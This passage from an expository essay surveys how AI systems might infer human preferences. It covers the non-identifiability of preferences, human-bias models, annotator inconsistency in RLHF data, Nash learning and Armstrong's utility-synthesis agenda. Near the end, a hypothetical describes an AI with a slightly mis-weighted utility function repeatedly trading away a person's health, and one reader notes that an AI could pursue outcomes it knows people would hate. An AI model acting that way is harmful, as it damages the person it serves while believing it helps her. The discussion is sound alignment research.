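All three readings fit both answers. We can also fill in their details so that they predict the same answer to every other question about choices or prices. If the assistant starts out 60% confident that the pricing is biased, it will then still be 60% confident after a million more answers to such questions.

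Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this. They treat a person's behaviour as the result of a reward function, which is a utility function over possible outcomes, and a planner, which is the procedure that turns those preferences into actions. The planner contains all of the person's good reasoning and biases. The AI observes only the behaviour and has to infer both the reward function and the planner from it.

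They proved that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner produces that behaviour from that reward function. Their proof uses a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces the observed behaviour. More data doesn't help, because the theorem holds even when the AI knows what the person would do in every situation. Whatever the AI does on the person's behalf, the loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour is at least half the largest possible loss.

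Scientists often have several theories that fit the same data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it, and they point out three absurd explanations that are all very short:

- The person wants nothing and just happens to behave this way.
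- The person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, and always succeeds.
- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do at each moment, and always fails.

A programmer can write any of these explanations by adding a few lines to a program for the person's behaviour. The correct explanation can't be much shorter than that program, because running its planner on its reward function must also produce the behaviour. It is probably much longer, because it has to specify which of the person's actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. For example, it has to specify why an irrelevant number changes what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue informally that the correct explanation is much longer, and they call this a conjecture. Their result also assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could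 invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single character.

An AI also can't use simplicity to tell the correct explanation from its exact opposite. Someone who prefers the P bet and picks the bet they prefer behaves just like someone who prefers the $ bet and picks the bet they like less. Reversing both the preferences and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the program, but an AI that accepted the reversed version would try to give people what they least want.

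The post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares this with two physical theories that make identical predictions. A physicist can use either one without knowing which is right. Similarly, an AI that only has to predict people's choices doesn't need to know which of the three readings of the reversal is right. It does need to know if it has to choose for them, because the readings lead to different advice about the swap.

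### Assumptions about human error

People work out what others want all the time, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about which preferences are likely and what counts as a mistake. They call these normative assumptions because no amount of observed behaviour can establish them.

In one example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet with a very strong hand. She may want his money and have calculated that his hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that his hand is stronger. These opposite goals lead to the same action. If we could see that she had estimated the odds from the cards, we would conclude that she wanted the money. Information about how a person decides can therefore help us work out what they want when behaviour alone can't, though we would still need to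 know what the steps in their reasoning meant.

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) shows what an AI can infer about people's preferences when it has a list of mistakes they might plausibly make. The model assumes that people may have false beliefs, may choose somewhat randomly, and may discount the future in a way that leads them to take $50 today after planning to wait for $80. It also assumes that some people foresee such lapses and others don't. A program then looks for the combinations of preferences, beliefs and biases that make a person's actions most probable.

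Evans and colleagues simulate people walking around a small town looking for lunch. One heads for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop on the way, and goes in. Another takes a longer route to the café that avoids the shop. If someone eats at the doughnut shop twice and takes the longer route to the café once, a standard model infers that they prefer doughnuts and treats the café trip as random. Evans and colleagues' model gives a 59% probability that they prefer the café, because the detour suggests they were avoiding temptation.

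They also showed the three trips to 50 people, and 27 of them (54%) thought the diner preferred the café, which is hardly different from an even split. The 59% also depends on the designer's assumptions, and rises if random choices are assumed to be less likely. And since the diner is imaginary, agreement with human judges shows only that the program's assumptions match theirs. Still, the program is an improvement on a model that can only count visits.

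An AI's assumptions about human biases need to be roughly right. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student underestimated the work. If an AI instead assumes that the student overvalues short-term pleasures, it may infer that the student enjoys writing late at night, and delete the draft so the student can write it again.

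Shah and colleagues tried to avoid wrong assumptions about people's biases by training a neural network to learn the biases of simulated people from their behaviour. Assuming that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks was not enough, because the same behaviour could come from someone who wanted the opposite and chose the worst actions for getting it. They also had to assume either that the person was close to optimal or that the designer already knew what the person wanted in some of the tasks. Learning the biases then gave better results than assuming the wrong ones, but the network's inaccuracy worsened the results by much more than this improvement.

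We could try applying their second assumption to the bets. Oprea's riskless sets of boxes have a known value, so a designer could measure how far each person's prices are from it and correct their price for the $ bet accordingly. This works only if people make the same errors with and without risk, which Oprea's critics dispute.

*Human irrationality* (2021) found in simulations that what an AI learned depended much less on the kind of irrationality a person had than on whether the AI knew which kind it was. For example, someone who can see only four steps ahead will walk to a small reward nearby. An AI that assumes they can see the whole map will conclude that the small reward is almost as good as the large one further away. Mistakes about the available options can be just as damaging. In an example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021), a shopper buys the product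 in flashy packaging because they can't properly evaluate the cheaper one, and a robot that doesn't account for this wrongly concludes that they like flashy packaging. In extreme cases, the robot learns the opposite of what the person wants.

No model of human error will ever be perfect, so it matters how quickly small mistakes in the model add up. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove that a tiny mistake can ruin the inference if an adversary designs it around the exact actions in the data. Under milder conditions, they prove that

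average squared error in the reward function ≤ (2 ÷ c) × average error in the human model.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the error in the human model, or how far its predicted probabilities are from the true ones. The constant c comes from the main condition, which is roughly that making an option more valuable never makes people less likely to choose it and then more likely again. When this condition holds, a better model of human error guarantees a tighter limit on the error in the inferred preferences.

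This limit is reassuring when the error in the human model is small, but a preference reversal is a large error. In Loomes and Pogrebna's experiment, people chose the P bet 80% of the time, but only 14% put a higher value on it. If an AI expects prices to favour the P bet 80% of the time, as choices do, the divergence is about 1.01. If the true figure for prices were 75%, the divergence would be about 0.007, so the limit on the resulting error is over 130 times looser for the reversal. Hong and colleagues also assume that the data would single out one reward function if the human model were correct, so their result doesn't solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem.

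*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) proves that it is easier to infer people's preferences from their yes-or-no decisions when they don't know all the facts, even if they don't decide optimally. Suppose a doctor treats patients whenever the chance of a disease is above 20%. At that threshold, a 20% chance of missing the disease is as bad to her as an 80% chance of treating someone needlessly, so she considers a missed case four times as bad as a needless treatment. If every case were obvious, we couldn't tell where her threshold was. But the paper's method estimates one fixed trade-off, and someone whose preferences reverse applies different trade-offs to different questions.

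Experience can help too, but only partly. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies people who are still learning and whose average results approach the best possible. In general, an AI can infer only which option they like best in each situation, not how they rank the rest. With a stronger assumption about how their mistakes depend on the stakes, it can estimate the whole reward function.

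So modest assumptions can be enough, but fitting the data well doesn't show that the assumptions are correct. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can match behaviour perfectly and still have the wrong rewards. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) gives a similar result for people who learn more from good news than from bad. An AI that only watches may be unable to tell such a person from an unbiased person facing different payoffs.

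### How language models learn from feedback

Developers of language models face this problem when they train on human judgements. The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which became widely known through ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes three steps:

1. Developers take a language model that has learned to continue text and train it to follow instructions and answer questions.
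2. People called annotators compare pairs of responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developers fit a reward model to these comparisons, usually with the Bradley-Terry formula.
3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from drifting too far from where it started.

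In the simplest version of the last step, training multiplies each response's original probability by e raised to its score, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. If two responses start out equally likely and one scores higher by 1, the higher-scoring one ends up with a probability of 73%. The response preferred in step two is therefore the one users will mostly see.

A reward model builds in the assumption of a single stable ranking. It takes a prompt and a response and returns one score, which can't depend on how the developers asked for the judgement, what else was on the screen, or what the annotator thought last week. If annotators pick one response when they see two together but rate the other more highly when they see each alone, the reward model still has to rank one above the other.

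*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) applies something like Armstrong and Mindermann's argument to comparisons of this kind. In its model, the log odds that someone picks one option over another equal the difference in value, multiplied by the attention they pay to it, plus a default, which is a pull towards one option regardless of its value. Take the P bet that 83% of people chose but only 26% priced higher, with log odds of 1.59 and −1.05. If people pay full attention, both of these explanations fit perfectly:

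| Assumed value | Default towards the P bet when choosing | Default towards the P bet when pricing |
|---|---|---|
| P bet better by 1 | 0.59 | −2.05 |
| $ bet better by 1 | 2.59 | −0.05 |

The paper proves that developers can't determine which is right by using a larger reward model or more comparisons unless they restrict what the defaults and attention can be.

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes giving less weight to answers from situations where bias is likely. This could help, because standard training treats all answers as equally noisy. But developers still have to identify those situations, and for the bets they would have to decide in advance whether to trust choices or prices.

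### Ghafouri and colleagues' evidence

We can't measure how often annotators contradict themselves in most training datasets, because nobody rates the same thing twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found two exceptions. In PRISM, people rated how much they liked AI responses. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. Both use scales of about 100 points.

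They used software that scores the similarity of two sentences to find pairs of very similar prompts that the same person had rated. They called a pair inconsistent if the ratings were at least 15 points apart.

| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Similar pairs | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median annotator's share of inconsistent pairs | 56.4% | 36.7% |
| Average gap between ratings | 23.7 points | 16.3 points |

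Of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM, only 65 had identical responses as well as identical prompts, and a person may have good reason to rate two different responses differently. In a robustness check in the same paper, 55% of 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM were inconsistent, so the rate depends heavily on which pairs are counted.

The PluriHarms figures come from only seven pairs of prompts. In four of them, Ghafouri and colleagues judged one prompt to be more harmful, so rating that prompt higher is not a mistake. The three pairs they considered equivalent are a better test, and in those 29% of the ratings differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average rating of the reworded version was also 15 points lower, so the wording had a systematic effect.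 In the four unequal pairs, 8% of annotators' answers rated the less harmful prompt more than 15 points higher.

### Non-attitudes and other types of response

The political scientist Philip Converse found in 1964 that many people who answered the same political question months apart gave almost unrelated answers. Researchers call answers like these non-attitudes, because the person has no opinion but answers anyway to be helpful or to avoid looking ignorant. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish them from three other types of response, and sorted 44 cases from PRISM in which someone had given different ratings to exactly the same response from the same AI model:

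| Type | Cases | Example | What developers should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to "Hello" got 10, 50 and 100 | Discard it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model got 87 and 54 | Ask more carefully |
| Measurement artefact | 4 | A reply that just repeated the prompt got 47 and 1 | Fix the task or screen annotators |
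| Genuine preference, not yet settled | 1 | A reply agreeing with a political statement got 63 and 85 | Use it for training |

The neutral answer might seem fair or evasive depending on what the annotator had in mind, but it's hard to see what view about greetings would justify both 10 and 100. These are interpretations, though. Ghafouri and colleagues judged whether a preference was plausible partly from the content, so it isn't surprising that they classified all 18 inconsistencies about generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They also sorted only inconsistent answers, so we can't conclude that about 57% of all answers are non-attitudes.

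Consistency doesn't guarantee a valid answer. One annotator may always read "helpful" as "informative" while another reads it as "emotionally supportive". Both annotators would pass every consistency test, but averaging their ratings would mix answers to two different questions.

### What happens when developers remove inconsistent annotators

To study the effects on training data, Ghafouri and colleagues used a second measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms prompts by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and measured how much each person's ratings varied within a theme. They divided that variation by the variation in random sets of the same person's ratings. A ratio near 1 means that knowing a prompt's theme barely helps predict how that person will rate it.

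The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts as 13.19 points more harmful on average than the other half. Ghafouri and colleagues describe this difference as the shift from removing inconsistent annotators, but removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by only about half as much, or 6.6 points, because that average already includes the consistent half.

They also report that removing inconsistent annotators changes the majority's verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. In this simulation, they repeatedly drew five annotators for each prompt and counted ratings above 50 as votes for "harmful". According to their appendix, the verdict changed for 17 prompts when they drew only consistent annotators instead of drawing from everyone, and for 11 when they drew only inconsistent ones. Only the first group of changes comes from removing inconsistent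 annotators, so the true share is lower if the 18.6% includes both. Small groups also disagree by chance, and comparing the result with draws from a random half of the annotators would show how much of the change is due to inconsistency.

The second measure has another problem. An annotator who rates every prompt about weapons near 100 will have a lower ratio than one who carefully separates mild prompts from serious ones. The "consistent" annotators may therefore just be stricter, which would explain the 13-point gap without implying that the other annotators' ratings are worse.

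Developers can't treat inconsistency as harmless noise if it goes along with more permissive ratings. They also can't easily screen for it, because age, education, politics and personality predicted almost none of it, and there was no separate group of bad annotators. On average, though, people's ratings varied less within a theme than in random sets, so the ratings contain information about what people think is harmful.

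### Objections to the argument

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the four types of response need different treatment, against the view that a better statistical model could account for these inconsistencies, for example by giving each annotator their own error rate. An answer that depends on the wording still gives some information about a person's values, while a random rating of a greeting gives none. They accept that if someone picks one response in 75% of contexts, training on this as a weak preference can be reasonable. A richer model could represent all of this, but *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* gives a reason to doubt that it could identify the preference from comparisons alone.

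Inattention is a simpler explanation. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that inconsistencies also occur among people who pass attention checks, and that they depend on the content and wording. This is convincing for the reactor prompts, where the average shifted, but less so for "Hello", because inattentive people and people with no opinion will both answer more or less at random. Developers should give such ratings little weight, whatever the cause.

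Cost is a weaker objection. Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of the items in a 10,000-annotation job would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Those repeats would be enough to find the least reliable annotators, but not to tell non-attitudes from constructed preferences.

Others might point out that current training seems to work, and that nobody knows how common the problem is in the datasets companies use. Ghafouri and colleagues concede that these questions are open, and that it is also unclear whether removing or down-weighting inconsistent answers would produce a better reward model. Until someone trains models with and without these changes and compares them, the case for changing training is mostly theoretical.

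Human feedback may also matter less than it used to. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, in its November 2026 version, describes RLHF as only one part of the training that follows the initial stage. Developers now also use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards where they can check whether an answer is correct, as in much of mathematics and programming. This method doesn't require anyone's preferences to be consistent. But there is no such check for whether a reply is tactful or a request is too dangerous to answer, and people are least likely to have settled views on these questions.

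### Ratings and comparisons

The PRISM and PluriHarms results show that people give inconsistent ratings, but not that comparisons would be better. Koriyama and Liang write that comparisons are often easier to collect and more reliable than numerical scores, but they cite this as an argument behind widely used methods and don't test it.

Choices and ratings favoured different microwaves in Nowlis and Simonson's experiment, so the two methods may well disagree systematically about AI responses too. Suppose one response explains a medical issue clearly in a paragraph and another is harder to follow but lists twelve studies. A reader who sees only the second may not know whether twelve is a lot. Twelve looks impressive next to a response that lists none. If Hsee and colleagues' explanation applies here, the clear response would do better in separate ratings and the one listing studies would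 do better in a direct comparison.

Noise alone will cause some disagreement between ratings and comparisons. Ghafouri and colleagues chose the 15-point threshold because it was about one standard deviation of the shifts in an annotator's scores. With errors of that size, someone who likes one response 10 points more than another will still give it the lower rating about a quarter of the time. So frequent disagreement wouldn't be enough to show a reversal. Researchers would need to have the same people do each task twice, and check whether ratings and comparisons disagree more than repeats of the same task do and whether the disagreements mostly favour the same kind of response.

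### Training without a single score

Koriyama and Liang point out that most variants of RLHF still reduce comparisons to one score per response, which can't represent a cycle. Nash learning from human feedback, which Rémi Munos and colleagues published in 2024, doesn't use these scores. Developers instead train a model to predict how likely people are to prefer one response to another. They then treat training as a game between two players, who each choose a mix of responses and try to have theirs preferred. The goal is a mix that no other mix can beat on average.

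In the earlier cycle, people pick A over B 70% of the time, B over C 70% of the time, and C over A 60% of the time. With no penalty for moving away from the original language model, the solution is to give A 40% of the time, B 20% and C 40%. Against this mix, each response wins as often as it loses. The Bradley-Terry model, by contrast, ranks C last.

Koriyama and Liang propose a different method, in which the AI repeatedly replaces its current response. It draws each new response from the original language model's distribution, but favours those that people prefer to the current one. In the cycle above, if the current response is B, the next will be A about 62% of the time, B again 27%, and C 11%. After many replacements, the shares of A, B and C stabilise.

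The three methods give very similar results for this cycle if the responses start out equally likely and all three methods measure preferences in log odds and use the same penalty:

| Method | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF with one score per response | 38% | 33% | 29% |
| Nash learning | 39% | 31% | 30% |
| Repeated replacement | 38% | 32% | 31% |

(The last row adds to 101% because of rounding.) This fits Koriyama and Liang's main theoretical result, that the methods nearly agree when the cyclic part of people's preferences is small. They also prove that in this case the first replacement gives roughly what RLHF would, using each response's average advantage over the others as its score, and that the second captures most of the effect of the cycle. If every step of the cycle is equally strong, all three methods give each response a third of the time.

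Neither method solves the problem of preference reversals. Both assign a number to each pair of responses instead of to each response, but a reversal gives the same pair two different numbers. If developers pool choices and prices, the result will still depend on the proportion of each. If they keep them separate, they will have to decide which should guide the AI when a user hasn't been asked to choose or to set a price.

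## Building one utility function out of conflicting preferences

An AI could combine a person's conflicting answers instead of choosing between them. Stuart Armstrong, who had proved with Mindermann that behaviour alone doesn't reveal what someone wants, set out a research agenda for this in 2019 and explains it in the Future of Life Institute podcast interview *Synthesizing a human’s preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). The AI would collect a person's many small, contradictory preferences and build one coherent utility function from them. Armstrong describes this as constructing a utility function because he doesn't assume there is a true one to discover. He gave the approach at least a 10% chance of leading to safe AI, and a 95% chance of producing some ideas that would help other approaches.

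### Partial preferences

Since many sets of preferences fit the same behaviour, Armstrong starts from how people think. Someone who avoids a dark alley imagines two walks home, one with a mugger and one without, and judges the first to be worse. Armstrong calls this judgement a partial preference. It compares situations that differ along a single dimension, and its weight reflects how strongly the person feels. He admits that treating these judgements as the person's preferences is an assumption that no observation could require.

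To read partial preferences directly, an AI would need to know which patterns in a brain stand for "rich" or "mugger". Armstrong suggests checking whether a pattern predicts facts outside the head, such as the person's bank balance. Brain scanners aren't yet nearly detailed enough for this, so for now the AI would have to rely on what people say when they have no reason to lie.

People have only a few things in mind at any moment, so the AI would also have to ask hypothetical questions. Such questions can create preferences that weren't there before, as Slovic argues. Armstrong therefore allows only short questions that don't lead the person through a chain of argument, and he wants to remove any incentive for the AI to steer the answers. But these restrictions don't prevent reversals, because "Which bet would you rather play?" and "What is the least you would sell it for?" are both short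 questions, and the AI would collect a partial preference from each.

### Putting preferences on one scale

The AI next groups similar partial preferences and extends them to situations the person has never considered. For example, a fear of muggers might become a dislike of violence and theft in general. The AI then puts the preferences on a common scale, multiplies each by its weight, and adds them up. Armstrong expects this to produce sensible compromises, because preferences are rarely complete opposites. An altruist with violent urges, for instance, could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

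The choice of scale can decide the result. Suppose someone's lunch options are a salad (A), a sandwich (B) and a burger (C), which they judge by health and pleasure:

| | Health | Pleasure | Total | Total with pleasure doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.6 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

With equal weights, the AI orders the sandwich. If it measures pleasure from 0 to 2 instead of from 0 to 1, it orders the burger. The person's feelings about each lunch are the same in both cases, and a utility scale has no natural unit, so neither version is more accurate. The AI orders the sandwich only if a unit of pleasure on the 0-to-1 scale counts for between 0.8 and 1.2 units of health.

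If the designer always scores the worst option on each scale 0 and the best 1, the result depends on which options are on the list. Suppose the café also sells a stale doughnut, with a health score of 0 and a pleasure score of −1. Rescaling pleasure to run from 0 to 1 again raises the salad's pleasure score to 0.5 and the sandwich's to 0.75. The salad now totals 1.5 and the sandwich 1.35, so adding a doughnut that nobody wants makes the AI order the salad. This resembles the decoy effect in the tenant's choice of flats.

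Armstrong also suggests setting the weights by the person's own views about how much of one thing is worth how much of another. That is more principled, but those views also depend on how the question is asked, as they did with the road safety programmes. Weights taken from such answers would contain the same reversal.

We can also combine preferences without adding their scores. For preferences about what kind of person to be, Armstrong suggests something close to taking the lowest score, so that a large gain on one can't make up for losing another. Under that rule, the sandwich wins with a lowest score of 0.5, since the other lunches each have a zero. It still wins if we double the pleasure scale, whereas adding the scores would then select the burger.

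### Preferences about preferences

People also have preferences about their own preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. Someone may wish to be more generous or to care less about food. In his method, a meta-preference raises or lowers the weights of the preferences it concerns.

Suppose pleasure has a weight of 2 and health a weight of 1, so the AI orders the burger. If the person wishes, with a weight of 1, that pleasure mattered less to them, the AI lowers pleasure's weight to 1 and orders the sandwich. If the wish has a weight of only 0.5, pleasure's weight falls to 1.5 and the AI still orders the burger, which scores 1.5 to the sandwich's 1.35. Armstrong intends this, so that a vague wish to be different can't outweigh something the person cares about deeply.

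People may also have views about the method itself, for example that simple principles should count for more. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, a sympathetic critique, the AI sorts the preferences by level, starts at the top, and updates its procedure after each level before moving down. This avoids some contradictions, but Armstrong has no general solution for preferences that refer to themselves, such as a wish to give less weight to all wishes of its own kind.

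Meta-preferences could settle some reversals. A person who thinks they get carried away by large prizes would want the AI to discount their price for the $ bet. But Lichtenstein's student saw that his answers conflicted and still didn't want to change any of them. He apparently had only a weak wish to be consistent, and it didn't favour either bet.

### Circular preferences

Armstrong's *Toy model piece #4* (2019) assigns the same utility to all options in a preference cycle that occurs within a single way of thinking. His example is someone who thinks that Australian cities get nicer as you go clockwise around the coast, which makes every city nicer than the one before it, all the way round. Options that form a chain, with a best and a worst, get evenly spaced utilities, and the difference in utility between best and worst is the same for every chain.

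This removes the cycle but can discard a lot of information. Suppose someone ranks ten cities from best to worst, but also says that the tenth is better than the first. If the AI treats all of this as one cycle, all ten cities tie. If it treats the last comparison as a separate partial preference with a tenth of the weight, the cities keep their original order. The result therefore depends on how the AI groups the answers.

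Giving every chain the same length causes another problem. If a traveller ranks three hotels and 21 arrival times, a step between neighbouring hotels is worth ten times a step between neighbouring arrival times, before the AI applies any weights. A finer timetable would make each step in arrival time matter even less.

When several ways of thinking produce a cycle, the AI adds up their preferences as usual. Suppose someone prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza with a weight of 5, pineapple to mushrooms with a weight of 4, and mushrooms to onions with a weight of 2. Each comparison adds its weight to the preferred topping's score and subtracts it from the other's. Onions score 5 − 2 = 3, pineapple scores 4 − 5 = −1, and mushrooms score 2 − 4 = −2. The AI orders onions, overruling the weakest preference, which was for mushrooms over onions. The least-squares method of Jiang and colleagues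 would also rank onions first. If all three weights were equal, the toppings would tie.

### Why Armstrong wants a utility function

Armstrong doesn't think people have utility functions, but he told the Future of Life Institute that he wants one for the AI because it is stable. An agent with any other kind of preferences will sometimes lose value for no reason, which pushes it to become more consistent, and nobody can predict what preferences it will end up with. He would rather start with an adequate utility function than let an AI's goals drift towards an unknown one. He also argues that utility functions are easier to transfer between situations or systems.

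The argument from lost value is strong against cyclic preferences, for the reasons Gustafsson and Rabinowicz give, but it doesn't show that an AI must rank every pair of options. An AI that leaves some pairs unranked can avoid exploitation by remembering its past trades. The argument from drift is more relevant, but it depends on whether such an AI would change its own preferences, and designers may be able to prevent that by other means.

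Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that utility functions ignore the possibility that some values are incommensurable, meaning that no common scale can measure them. Armstrong's method would always put a number on the trade-off between literacy and long life, even for someone who had thought hard about it and concluded that there wasn't one. (A multi-utility representation could leave that comparison open.)

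### The toy robot

Armstrong worked through the whole procedure in *Full toy model for preference learning* (October 2019). An imaginary robot sorts blue eggs, called bleggs, and red cubes, called rubes, from a conveyor belt into bins. It has preferences about where each object should go, and the strength of these preferences varies with the wording of the question. It also has meta-preferences that it should treat bleggs and rubes alike and that only the bins should matter.

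Armstrong's method produced a utility function with some odd values. The robot dislikes bleggs moving along the belt, but it has no preference between a blegg on the belt and one on the floor. When no preference links two groups of situations, the method gives them the same average utility. If each move along the belt costs one point, a blegg's four positions on the belt are worth 2, 1, 0 and −1, and leaving the room is worth −2. The utility function therefore rates a blegg that has just arrived above one on the floor, although the robot never expressed that preference. In this case the meta-preference about the bins removed the problem. But one reader of an earlier version pointed out that the same rule could give prosperous worlds and desperately poor ones the same average utility if the person had only compared worlds within each group.

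The robot can also prefer that uncertain answers count for less. The method then subtracts the standard deviation of each weight from its average. This could go badly wrong for people, though it seems a natural way to handle inconsistent answers. A parent's wish to be with their children might have an average weight of 10 and a standard deviation of 8, because children are sometimes exhausting. The same parent's liking for chocolate might have an average weight of 3 and a standard deviation of 0.5. After the subtraction, chocolate would have a weight of 2.5 and being with the children a weight of only 2.

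The robot example illustrates the method but doesn't test it. Armstrong wrote the robot's preferences himself and assumed that machine learning would correctly recognise which differences between its answers were unimportant. He looked for a real machine learning system to use instead but couldn't find a suitable one. He published further posts on the subject until 2021, but there seems to be no published test of the full method on real people.

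Armstrong had told the Future of Life Institute that the hardest part was that people's values are underdefined, and his later work took up this problem. For example, voters may believe in resisting tyrants and in respecting elections, but have no settled view about an elected leader who starts to behave like a tyrant. AXRP's podcast interview *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) describes his work on how an AI could extend a concept sensibly to unfamiliar cases, such as deciding whether a new combination of sausage and bread is a hot dog. This could help the AI extend partial preferences, but it doesn't determine how to weigh preferences that conflict.

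### What the person would want if they knew more

An older proposal is that an AI should do what people would want if they were wiser and better informed. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines a man who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond. The diamond is in box B, so a helpful friend would give him box B. Yudkowsky extends this idea to what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. The AI would act on the wishes that humanity as a whole would share.

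Yudkowsky calls self-contradiction "muddle". Someone's wishes are muddled if they would complain about not getting a banana but wouldn't want it once they had it. He gives muddled wishes less weight, so a strong, clear wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60%. If people's wishes are too chaotic to predict, an early version of the AI should leave the problem alone, ask a programmer, or shut down safely. Armstrong's method, by contrast, is supposed to produce a utility function for everyone.

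Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's proposal, discusses how an AI could help someone with circular preferences among three pizza toppings. The AI could give them the topping they would pick if offered all three at once, or the one they would enjoy most. It could let them choose and only make sure the pizza isn't poisonous. Or it could work out what they would ask for if someone explained preference reversals to them. If that varied too much with the explanation, the AI would use one of the other options instead.

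In Lichtenstein and Slovic's interviews, some people changed an answer after a little persuasion, while others needed much more or refused. An AI that tried to predict what these people would want after an explanation would have to decide how hard the imaginary explainer should push. Going back to the other answers isn't neutral either, because the topping someone would pick from all three may not be the one they would enjoy most. The designer again has to decide which standard takes priority, as with health and pleasure at lunch.

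Yudkowsky accepts that the programmers' choices will make a huge difference, and that different reasonable starting definitions might lead to different final ones. He hopes the first version will be good enough to work out a better method to replace it, but the first version still determines what counts as better. Arbital also describes the proposal as too complicated for the first advanced AI.

Armstrong objects mainly that pursuing consistency through reflection could make people lose preferences they value. Someone who wants nothing is perfectly consistent, so consistency is a poor sign that the process has gone well. His own method corrects factual mistakes but otherwise leaves people much as they are, so the utility function of a cruel person with no wish to be kinder will also favor cruelty.

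The two approaches can therefore disagree about the same person. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but believes hatred is never a good reason to kill and hopes to outgrow it. Yudkowsky would leave the murder out of Fred's wishes, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. In Armstrong's method, Fred's disapproval of his hatred is a meta-preference, so the result would depend on whether it was strong enough to cancel the hatred, or whether Fred's other preferences outweighed it.

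### Objections and replies

One objection to both proposals is that their results depend mostly on the designers' assumptions. Armstrong largely agrees. *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* argues that an AI can't get the assumptions it needs about human preferences and biases just by observing people, so somebody has to put them in. But he thinks the details may not matter much, because he expects that many reasonable methods will give different utility functions but all avoid disasters.

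The lunch example partly supports him. The stale doughnut is no healthier than the burger and much less pleasant, so it loses to the burger under any positive weights on health and pleasure. But the salad, the sandwich and the burger each won under at least one reasonable method. This disagreement is harmless at lunch, but it would be serious if the AI were deciding whether a patient should have a painful operation that might extend their life.

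This also makes it hard to call the result the person's values. Two companies could start with the same answers from the same person, make different reasonable choices, and build AIs that pursue different goals on her behalf. Her meta-preferences might favour one method over the other, but the AI also needs a method for combining those, and at the top level it has to use the designer's default. Someone who thinks people construct their preferences could reply that no correct function exists. That may be true, but then a designer can claim at most that the person could accept the function.

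A powerful AI could also turn small errors in a utility function into large losses. Suppose health and pleasure matter equally to someone, but her AI overrates pleasure by 10%. It still orders the sandwich. Now suppose it also manages the rest of her life, and can repeatedly trade 1 unit of her health for 0.95 units of pleasure. Each trade makes her worse off by 0.05, but the AI calculates a gain of 1.1 × 0.95 − 1 = 0.045, so it takes every such trade it can find. A more powerful AI can find more of them, and a thousand would leave her 50 units worse off.

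Armstrong replies that the utility function would also include her other preferences, such as a strong one against ruining her health, and would favor caution about extreme situations. He adds that if we can see that an outcome is terrible, a very intelligent AI will see it too. One reader objects that the method builds the utility function before the AI pursues it, so the AI's intelligence can't repair a faulty method. An AI could understand that people would hate an outcome and still pursue it. Armstrong answers that he was assuming someone had already defined the ideal method well and told the AI to approximate it. His reply therefore addresses errors in the approximation but not in the definition.

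Yudkowsky suggests the more practical safeguard of requiring much stronger evidence before the AI acts on a person's behalf than before it holds back. This limits the damage from a wrong weight, but the AI will also help less often.

### Consistent AIs for inconsistent people

Some defenders of utility functions argue that an AI should be consistent even where the person it serves isn't. Nobody can fully satisfy contradictory preferences. If someone prefers onions to pineapple, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions, whatever the AI orders will go against one preference, so it loses little by settling on a topping and sticking to it. The AI could instead copy the person's inconsistencies, but no existing theory describes them accurately enough to build an AI around. Expected utility theory also describes people badly, but there are arguments that it is a good standard to aim for.

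The AI has a good reason to act consistently, but that reason doesn't determine which consistent utility function it should use. A function fitted only to the prices a person states is as consistent as one fitted only to their choices. The drawback of using a single function is also greater when the person's preferences are incomplete rather than contradictory, because the AI then adds a preference the person never had.

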